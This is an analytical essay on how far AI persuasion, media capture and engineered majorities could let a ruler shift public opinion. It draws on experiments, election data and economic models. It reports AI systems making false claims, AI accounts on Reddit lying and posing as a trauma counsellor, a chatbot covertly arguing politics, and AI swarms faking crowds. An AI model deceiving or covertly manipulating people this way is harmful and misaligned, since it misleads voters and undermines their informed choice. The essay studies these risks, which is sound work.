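Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. In the typical version of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

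The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Another method needs less computing power and worked better on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best, then sent the reply it picked. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A ruler therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI to persuade people this well. With the best combination of methods, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

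The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations, most of them about ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

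| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

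### Why the number of claims matters more than their accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so false claims seem to have helped too. Whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

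This evidence doesn't prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion, because the experiment changed the length and speed of the replies together, and the comparison of claims is a correlation. The earlier study suggests that false claims aren't especially persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Models seem to make false claims as a by-product of trying to say a lot. The claims of a GPT-4o version released in March 2025 were accurate 78 percent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 percent when it was told to fill its arguments with information.

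A ruler with a weak case can still find claims to support it. Having to argue from evidence constrains the ruler less if listeners respond to the amount of evidence and can't tell which parts are true. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation with the same chatbot could move people in either direction on a universal basic income, shifting supporters against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22.

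### Experiments during real elections

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies they have rarely considered. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025). They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

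In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. In terms of votes, Futurism reports that the Harris chatbot won over about one in 21 American participants and the Trump chatbot about one in 35.

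These effects are larger than those of typical television advertisements, but the American ones are much smaller than chatbots' effects on policy opinions. By late 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, and a chatbot could tell them little that was new. The same researchers found much larger effects on opinions of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which few voters had thought about. As Lenz's findings would suggest, AI may help a ruler more in passing an obscure law than in staying in office.

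The participants in all these studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues tested Porter's point directly in an eight-week experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks, paying them to have at least ten conversations a week on whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For one group, the chatbot began arguing against each person's view on a basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion.

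After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation at the end of the study, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

This is partly because 40 percent of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered it. The researchers had chosen a basic income as the topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they had expected nearly everyone to encounter the persuasion. But five weeks in, only a third had seen the chatbot mention a basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot brought up a basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

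But not hearing an argument explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on people who heard one because of the experiment. Getting the argument to everyone would therefore only double the effect, and an open conversation would still be about five times as powerful.

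Most of that remaining gap probably comes from the weakness of the arguments. The hidden arguments were typically about a quarter as long as those in an open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the day before it, the estimated effect of hearing one was 0.14, although these people may have differed from the rest. The same two models could persuade more strongly. In a separate experiment where people had to discuss a basic income, they moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

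A persuader, then, lacks people's sustained attention, which takes more than contact to get. A chatbot could get more of it by raising politics more often and arguing at greater length, but users would notice. They rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than an ordinary chat for "trying to persuade" them, and the hidden arguments 0.13 higher. A company or government that wants a large effect may therefore have to persuade people openly.

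The experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote. The estimated shift from hidden persuasion on a hypothetical ballot was 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The researchers also deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive. But they chose an issue on which opinion should be easy to move, and they paid people to keep talking.

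Few people seek out political conversations with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election. Even if all of those 8 percent had an openly persuasive conversation as effective as the one about a basic income, overall support would move by only about 1.7 percentage points.

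### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Many campaigns used AI to text voters during the 2026 American midterms. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, called himself "pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters anyway, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

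Earlier that year, a group supporting the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election messaged more than a million voters through the company Convos. According to Deseret News (2026), this produced more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, only about one for every hundred voters messaged. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group aimed the chatbot at undecided voters. If it had won over one person in 21, as the Harris chatbot did, 10,000 conversations would have gained fewer than 500 votes.

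Vendors sometimes give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of the texting company Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. But Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be true if the company texted the same people several times.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the midterms to argue that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to politics. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Among people who openly discussed a basic income, support shifted by 21 percentage points. If everyone who replied to the campaign had been that persuadable, support among all the voters texted would have moved by about a third of a point. If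 only those who stayed engaged had been, the shift would have been about a twentieth of a point.

Tadepalli also looks for effects in the national results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

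This second argument is much weaker than the first. The experiments suggest that conversation is what makes AI unusually persuasive, and AI-generated advertisements don't converse with voters. Polls would also have reflected any persuasion that happened before the last interviews. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, because they had other problems, including anger about AI itself. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' opposition to data centres influenced key races and that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The results rule out an enormous advantage for the side that spent more on AI advertising, but not an effect of a point or two.

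### Why cheap arguments don't make cheap votes

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that AI does little to make getting attention cheaper. Simon cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which counts the cost of finding an audience as well as the cost of convincing it. It estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods.

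In Kunievsky's model, a saving of that size would change little. If every shift in opinion became 25 to 52 percent cheaper, and cost still rose with the square of the shift, a ruler could afford to move opinion only 15 to 44 percent further. A ruler who could previously afford a 10-point shift could now afford one of 11.5 to 14.4 points. That ruler could pass more policies, but not one that two-thirds of the public opposed. Free AI-written arguments would not help much more, because most of the cost would be in getting people to listen.

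Foreign propaganda campaigns have had the same trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

AI does better where people have come to have their minds changed. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts changed more minds than about 98 percent of human users. GPT-4o had scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, which asked contractors to rate arguments written in the style of the same forum. The AI accounts also lied freely,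 and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Nobody had paid the people on the forum to talk to an AI, so AI persuasion clearly can work outside a survey. But these people had already decided to read the replies, and most political campaigns fail to get people to read their arguments.

Linch still thinks current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include attracting attention and building relationships. This is a personal estimate, but it fits the evidence better than an estimate based only on the experiments or only on the midterms would.

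### When the persuader is the state

The failure of campaign texts is weak evidence about what rulers could do, because governments, unlike campaigns, can require people to listen. A government sets the school curriculum, may run the main broadcaster, and could make people talk to a chatbot before they renew a licence or claim a benefit.

Compulsory conversations would need to involve only a minority of voters. If one open conversation shifts support by 21 percentage points among those who have it, a ruler who needs to move the whole public from 45 to 50 percent must make about 24 percent of voters have one shortly before the vote. Voters who resented the requirement would probably be harder to persuade. If their suspicion weakened the effect by 28 percent, as the strongest warning of bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the ruler would need about a third of voters. A state that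 controls services everyone uses could still reach that many, but texts that only one person in fifty answers would reach far too few.

Nobody has measured the effect of compulsory political conversations with AI, but economists have studied older methods. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2017) examined a reform of China's high-school textbooks that the government intended to influence students' political views. Provinces introduced the new curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only students who started high school after their province's change used the new books. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, using provinces that changed at other times to allow for differences between year groups.

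The new books often had the intended effect. When asked as undergraduates, after the lessons had ended, students who had used them viewed China's government more favourably, were more likely to consider China democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that the books changed their behaviour was mixed.

Getting into Peking University requires an outstanding score on an entrance exam that covers the textbooks, so these students had probably studied them more closely than most. They also knew the approved answers, and some may have repeated them without believing them. But the comparison also understates the influence of schooling, because both groups had used textbooks approved by the same government. It measures the effect of changing the message, not the effect of having a state curriculum at all.

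Schools also change public opinion slowly. Suppose each year's school leavers make up 2 percent of the electorate, and the curriculum persuades 20 percent of them. Support then rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, so a five-point shift takes more than 12 years. Changing the curriculum is therefore much more useful to a party that expects to rule for decades than to a president who needs to win a referendum next spring.

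Broadcasting moves opinion faster. Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with strong and weak radio signals. Before the election of September 1930, the stations carried news favourable to the democratic government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and turned the radio over to Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis.

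Few historical cases come closer to showing that whoever controls a mass medium can win support for either of two opposite causes. The comparison between places with good and bad reception shows that radio contributed to the Nazi vote's rise from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Most of that rise may have had other causes, however, because the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents, and only about a quarter of households had a radio.

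Adena and colleagues also found that propaganda could backfire when it clashed with what listeners already believed, even after the Nazis had taken control of the radio and silenced their critics. Antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer where antisemitism had historically been low.

The German case involved less compulsion than the Chinese one, since people bought radios because they wanted to listen, and the government took over a medium that already had their attention. Whoever controls the suppliers of chatbots has a similar opportunity, but the hidden-persuasion experiment shows that an audience isn't enough when its members choose the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe expects a recipe, not the hour of politics that a radio speech can deliver. A ruler could deal with this by using AI where the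 state already chooses the subject, such as in a compulsory civics course. Pupils would have to use the chatbot, as they do a textbook, and it could also answer each pupil's objections.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept that a conversation can move opinion a lot, so measuring how many points it moves will not settle the disagreement. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. That would help, but their own results show that the number of contacts is a poor guide to whether anyone paid attention. It would be better to measure what share of voters follow a full argument on a given policy without being paid to, and how far it moves the opinions of those who do.

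For election campaigns, the most convincing test would use actual votes. A campaign could choose half the voting districts in a state at random, send AI texts to willing recipients there, and compare the official results with those in the other half. The test would have to be very large, since a simple survey would need more than 300,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of a third of a percentage point. The absence of visible effects in the midterms therefore can't show that AI had none. Campaigns already text millions of voters, so a test this large is feasible, and the main obstacle is persuading a campaign not to send the texts in half the state.

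Testing how far a state could shift opinion with AI is harder, because forcing citizens to hear propaganda for an experiment would be unethical. If a government introduced AI in schools or public services region by region, researchers could compare regions, as Cantoni and colleagues did with textbooks. They would need records of what the AI told people, and anonymous surveys so that people had no reason to repeat the approved answer.

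Either kind of study would also need to test whether the same method works for opposite policies. In a voluntary experiment, researchers could have the AI argue equally hard for a policy in some places and against it in others. If the AI won many votes for a well-supported policy but few against it, a ruler who used it would still need a good case. If it won about as many either way, and enough to decide ordinary votes, the ruler could get a majority for whichever policy they preferred.

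## Whether rival persuaders restore the limit

Even if an AI could win a majority for either of two opposite policies, a ruler might gain little from it, because opponents could use the same AI to argue back. If both sides reach the same voters equally well, their efforts may cancel out. But a ruler who can keep rivals out of the media, or deny them good AI, has much less to fear from them. Kunievsky's model covers neither case, because its two elites never campaign at the same time.

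Suppose 45 percent of the public supports a policy and the ruler raises support to 55 percent. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift, opponents can bring support back to just below half for about a quarter of what the ruler spent.

Rival persuaders need to get a similar price to the ruler's, though. Suppose both sides spend the same amount, but any given shift in opinion costs the opponents four times as much. If cost rises with the square of the shift, then when the ruler gains 10 points, the opponents take back only 5, and the policy just passes. If persuasion then becomes four times cheaper for everyone, the ruler gains 20 points, the opponents take back 10, and the policy passes with 55 percent. The opponents' relative disadvantage is the same, but the ruler's net gain has doubled from 5 points to 10. If the effects of rival campaigns simply add up, cheaper persuasion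 makes unequal access more important.

### What it costs to silence the news

A ruler can pay the media to ignore critics instead of out-arguing them. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled what this costs. In the model, some rulers are bad, and media outlets sometimes obtain proof of this. Outlets that publish the proof share the audience for it equally. The ruler privately offers each outlet money or favours to keep quiet. If they all accept, voters learn nothing and re-elect the ruler. If even one publishes, everyone finds out and the ruler loses office.

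Suppose the story is worth $10 million to an outlet that runs it alone, but only $2 million to each of five outlets if they all run it. To silence all five, the ruler must still give each one $10 million of benefit, because any outlet could have the whole audience to itself if the other four kept quiet. If the favours have to be secret, the ruler might have to spend $2 to give an outlet $1 of benefit. Silence then costs $20 million per outlet. A ruler who gains $50 million from staying in office can afford to silence two outlets but not three. If there are three, the ruler pays none of them, because the third would still run the story.

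In general, the ruler captures the media if n × τ × a is no more than r, where n is the number of outlets, τ is what the ruler must spend to deliver $1 of benefit to an outlet, a is what the story is worth to an outlet that runs it alone, and r is the ruler's gain from staying in office. Besley and Prat expect τ to be low when the state owns the outlet, or when a private owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003, for example, the group that made Fiat cars controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers.

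Across 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market and 5.2 years elsewhere. This fits the model, but long-serving rulers have also had more time to acquire newspapers.

AI makes it cheap to start a news site, but more sites don't necessarily make the press more expensive to silence. When Besley and Prat let the outlets in their model choose how much to spend on investigation, only a few invest heavily, and the ruler has to bribe only those that find something. Sites that repeat other people's reporting add nothing to what the ruler must pay, however many there are, because they have no story if the investigators keep quiet.

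### The price list in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran Peru in the 1990s in the name of President Alberto Fujimori, left unusually good evidence of these prices. He bribed legislators, judges and media owners, kept their receipts and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare what he paid each group.

| Group | Approximate total per month |
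|---|---|
| Television channels | More than $3 million |
| Legislators | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000 (partly a guess) |

Montesinos needed only ten more votes for a majority in Congress and could choose among 69 opposition members, so none of them could charge much. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could do him serious harm by itself. The channels' owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have swayed them, but their channels were deep in debt, which should have made them cheaper to bribe.

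Channel N, a small cable station, never took a bribe. In September 2000, an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly to an audience in the tens of thousands. The bribed channels began showing it too, and the government collapsed.

A single holdout helped bring the ruler down, as Besley and Prat's model predicts, but the model leaves out two things that mattered in Peru. One is that an honest outlet doesn't inform everyone. Newspapers such as *El Comercio* had criticised the government without toppling it, and Montesinos dismissed them as too small to worry about. The other is that a ruler who can confiscate a channel need not pay whatever its owner asks. Baruch Ivcher, the owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. After the channel broadcast investigations of the secret police,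 the government stripped him of his citizenship and a judge handed control to friendlier shareholders, although this brought protests in Lima and condemnation abroad.

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that autocrats have largely replaced mass terror with the manipulation of public opinion. These rulers hold elections and stay popular by convincing the public that they are competent. They use propaganda, and they buy off or censor the informed minority who know better. They depend on approval more than a tyrant does, because they stay in power through popularity rather than fear. But that dependence restrains them only if their critics can reach people outside the informed minority.

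### When more outlets make silence cheaper

In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) changed Besley and Prat's model so that one outlet no longer informs everyone. Many voters don't look for political news and learn about a scandal only if their usual outlet covers it. With enough outlets, the ruler can leave a few free and still win. Those free outlets compete for the audience that any other outlet would gain by publishing, so the ruler can pay that outlet less to stay silent.

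Suppose the ruler survives if at most a fifth of outlets run the story, and an outlet's profit rises with the square of its share of the audience for political news. A sole publisher still earns $10 million, and the ruler still has to spend $2 to deliver $1.

| Outlets | Cost of silence if one report informs everyone | Cost if the ruler can leave a fifth free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 million | $40 million |
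| 4 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 10 | $200 million | $18 million |
| 50 | $1 billion | $7 million |

With ten outlets, the ruler leaves two alone and silences the other eight. If one of those eight published, it would get a third of the audience and a ninth of the profit, so silencing each one costs only $2.2 million. A ruler who gains $50 million from office can't capture a market with four outlets but can easily capture a market with ten.

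The result depends on an outlet's profit rising faster than its audience. If profit were proportional to audience, the cost of silence would not fall towards zero as outlets multiplied. Trombetta and Rossignoli's argument still weakens the hope that having many outlets will protect the public, especially if AI splits audiences among many small sources.

### Why a ruler who cannot silence rivals might tell the truth

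Rivals can also make it pointless to mislead people. In the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, a lenient inquiry raises a policy's chance of approval from 30 to 60 percent. But when the inquiry clears the policy, voters are only 50 percent sure of it, just enough to approve, so a rival could change their minds by raising a little doubt.

Suppose an opponent commissions a harsh inquiry. If a policy would work, the inquiry calls it "sound" only 1 percent of the time and "doubtful" otherwise. It always calls a policy that would fail "doubtful". Voters who were 50 percent sure the policy would work are 49.7 percent sure after hearing "doubtful", and they reject it. The chance of approval falls from 60 percent to 0.3 percent.

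The ruler now does better with a perfectly accurate inquiry, because nothing the opponent adds can change the minds of voters who know the truth. The policy then passes whenever it would work, which is 30 percent of the time. The opponent can also hold the ruler to 30 percent by publishing the truth, so neither side will accept a worse result than the truth would give it. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that when persuaders have directly opposed interests, voters typically learn the truth in every equilibrium.

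*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds more generally that greater competition tends to increase the information people get. The result requires that every persuader can choose any test, including one designed to complement a rival's. An opponent can then always supply exactly what the ruler left out.

Real opponents often can't restore the limit because they lack access to the evidence. When a government controls the casualty lists, nobody else can count the dead. Ravindran and Cui show that when each side has very few kinds of evidence to offer, adding an opponent can reduce what people learn. Rivals may also share an interest in silence, as two parties would if the same industry funded both. Voters must also see every message for competition to restore the limit, but the persuader in Heese and Lauermann's model succeeds by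 sending messages privately.

Opponents may not know the truth either. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who is willing to choose partly at random can still get honest reports from persuaders who see the facts imperfectly. An official might conceivably do that, but a country is unlikely to accept a referendum decided partly by chance.

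People also reveal less in practice than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) ran an experiment in which two rivals provided information publicly, one after the other. Together they revealed more than a single persuader did, but much less than the whole truth.

Even full disclosure restores only the judgment of an informed majority. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022), in *Public Persuasion in Elections*, find that competition between two media outlets with opposite loyalties can reveal all the facts before a referendum, yet voters may be worse off on average than if they had known less. For instance, an informed majority may pass a policy that benefits it slightly but greatly harms everyone else.

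### Competing ways to describe an issue

Those models assume that voters weigh evidence correctly, but people also respond to the wording of a choice. In a well-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone. Most prefer the gamble when they are told instead that 400 will certainly die under the same programme.

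The political scientist James Druckman tested whether competition weakens the effect of wording in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Some participants saw a problem described one way and then the opposite way. Others discussed it in groups, some of which mixed people who had seen different descriptions. Seeing both descriptions, or talking in a mixed group, greatly reduced the effect and often eliminated it.

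Hearing both descriptions of the disease shows people that they differ only in wording. Most rival political descriptions are not equivalent. One side may call a hate group's rally a matter of free speech and the other a matter of public safety, and both descriptions are accurate. Chong and Druckman studied issues like this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They found that competition changed the influence of such descriptions without eliminating it, and that a description's strength mattered more than how often people heard it.

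This is encouraging for opponents with a good case and a small budget. But the description people hear last tends to have the most effect, which favours a government that can deliver its final message just before the vote. It is also unclear whether two equally good AI persuaders would cancel each other out. Each conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had only one persuader, with no rival to argue the other side.

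### What AI changes about access

AI may help small groups more than governments, which could already afford large staffs. A tenants' association that could never hire canvassers can now hold thousands of text conversations. It may not need an AI company's permission, since open models can also persuade well after some extra training. A ruler would find it hard to keep these models from rivals.

Rivals without AI would struggle to compete. Hackenburg and colleagues let elite debaters spend about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. The debaters became only 1 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. The researchers warn that access to the most powerful AI could decide political contests that now depend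 on human skill.

If the best AI comes from a few suppliers, they have power over both sides. A supplier decides through training and instructions what its model will argue, and it can refuse to serve a campaign. The campaign would notice a refusal, but it might not notice if the model made 30 factual claims per conversation for one side and 15 for the other, even though the number of claims correlates strongly with how persuasive a conversation is. A supplier may also have its own stake in the result, such as when the vote is on a law to regulate AI.

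A ruler could try to influence the suppliers, much as Montesinos influenced television. In Besley and Prat's terms, τ is low for a company that wants government contracts or permits for data centres, because the government can reward it without an obvious bribe. If four companies serve nearly all voters, the ruler has only four to win over. A company that held out would inform only its own users, so the ruler might tolerate it, as in Trombetta and Rossignoli's model. But a supplier with customers in many countries could lose a lot of business if they found out that it had slanted its model for one government, so the ruler would have to offer it more to cooperate.

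### Crowds that do not exist

Opponents can answer an argument, but answering it does not correct a false impression of what other people think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, and adapt to replies with little human supervision. A swarm could post in many communities at once and make a fringe view look like a majority view with cross-party support. People who take their cues from others might then adopt it without hearing any good reason to.

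Most of this is a projection. In Russia's human-run 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can remove some of the limits on such campaigns, including cost and slowness to adapt. A swarm would still need to get real people's attention, which has been difficult for AI persuaders so far.

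Where a swarm does get attention, rival messages are a poor remedy. Suppose 1,000 real people post about a policy and 80 percent of them oppose it. A ruler adds 2,000 fake supporters, so 73 percent of the accounts now appear to support it. Opponents with good arguments may convince readers that the policy is bad, yet leave them thinking that most people want it. If the opponents add 2,000 fake accounts too, apparent support falls to 44 percent, still more than twice the true figure. As both sides keep adding accounts at the same rate, the apparent result approaches an even split, whatever people really think.

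False impressions of this kind matter most when people will act only if they expect others to join them. McMillan and Zoido think television frightened Montesinos partly because viewers of a broadcast learn about a crime and also learn that everyone else knows. A swarm could do the reverse by making the government's opponents seem fewer than they are. If people would protest only alongside 30 percent of the public, making the opposition look like 10 percent could keep them at home, even if they still despised the government.

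Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones. Outrage often spreads further than civil argument, and honest groups won't impersonate people. A secret ballot or a poll of randomly chosen people works better, although people still have to trust whoever counts the results. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search constantly for coordinated accounts and publish audited figures on them. They are more wary of letting governments deploy AI agents to correct false claims, since a ruler could use the same agents against critics.

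### Facts about access that would decide the dispute

Rival campaigns with equal spending cancel out only if the same voters hear both. If each side talks only to its own supporters, or one side speaks last, a ruler may still shift opinion a lot. Researchers could measure which messages reach which voters, and when, by asking a random sample of voters to share the political messages and chatbot conversations they received before a vote.

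It also matters whether suppliers' models are equally persuasive for both sides. Testers could use each major model to persuade randomly assigned people for or against the same policies, then compare how far opinions moved. A gap might only mean that one side had the better case. But if one company's model did badly for the opposition while rival models did well with the same arguments, the company would be the likelier cause.

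The same tests could show what opponents would lose if every major supplier refused to serve them. If an open model run on their own computers moved opinion almost as far as a supplier's model for the same money, a refusal would do them little harm. If it moved opinion only half as far, they would be as badly placed as the opponents who faced four times the ruler's cost.

Useful measures of the risk of capture are how many suppliers and investigative news outlets reach most of the public, and how much each depends on the government. A government could silence two that relied on its contracts more easily than several large ones with little to gain from it.

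Even if a government's opponents had AI as good as its own, they would still lack the audiences that only a state can compel. If the government put a chatbot in every civics class, its opponents would need to see what the chatbot told pupils and have a right to reply in the same class.

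## Whether protective rules survive an engineered majority against them

Rules such as a right of reply, a two-thirds threshold, a compulsory waiting period or a citizens' panel protect a government's opponents only while they remain law. A ruler who can persuade the public to accept a policy can also try to persuade it to abolish a rule that blocks the policy.

California's voters once weakened a supermajority rule with a smaller share of the vote than the rule required. Barbera and Jackson (2000) explain in *Choosing How to Choose* that school bonds needed the support of two thirds of voters, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a bond under either the old rule or the new one.

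### Rules for changing the rules

The obvious repair, requiring two thirds to change the two-thirds rule, leads to a regress, because someone could then change that requirement, so it needs protection too, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this regress in 1962 and, Barbera and Jackson think, avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

Levinson (2011) observes that lawyers and political scientists often explain lasting constitutional commitments by pointing to courts, federalism or the separation of powers. This only "pushes the puzzle back", because a majority strong enough to override a right may also be strong enough to override the court that protects it. For the rules to last, people must have some reason to leave them alone. They may prefer the existing rules, or they may expect others to block any attempt to change them.

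### Voting rules that vote to keep themselves

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule has enough supporters to be adopted under the existing one. In their model, people choose a rule before they know what proposals are coming. Each person knows only how likely he is to favour change, and wants the rule most likely to give him the result he will want.

In one example, six of ten people are reformers, who each have a 99 percent chance of favouring any given change. The other four are cautious and each have a 1 percent chance of favouring it. The reformers want four votes to be enough to pass a change. If only three people back a proposal, they are almost certainly three of the six reformers, so any one reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four people back it, the chance is nearly two in three. By the same reasoning, the cautious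 people want to require eight votes.

| Votes needed to pass anything | Who wants a different rule | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | All ten, who want more | Yes |
| 4 | The four cautious people, who want 8 | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers, who want 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Both groups, in opposite directions | No |
| 8 | The six reformers, who want 4 | No |
| 9 or 10 | All ten, who want fewer | Yes |

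Only seven and eight are self-stable. Simple majority, which is six votes here, is not.

Barbera and Jackson assume people's expectations are fixed. If a ruler can change them, a stable rule can fall quickly. Suppose the ten people need seven votes to make a change, and the requirement can't go below six. The ruler persuades one cautious person that the coming reforms will suit him. There are now seven reformers, enough to cut the requirement to six. A month later the convert changes his mind, but the requirement stays at six because the four cautious people would need two more votes to raise it again.

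Making people more alike can also lead them to abandon a supermajority rule. Barbera and Jackson show that if everyone is equally likely to favour change, everyone prefers simple majority, even if they all expect to oppose nearly every proposal. This is because each person is more likely to be in the majority on any vote than in the minority. A ruler who gave the whole public the same expectations would therefore create unanimous support for replacing a two-thirds rule with simple majority, so the rule would fall even if changing it required unanimity.

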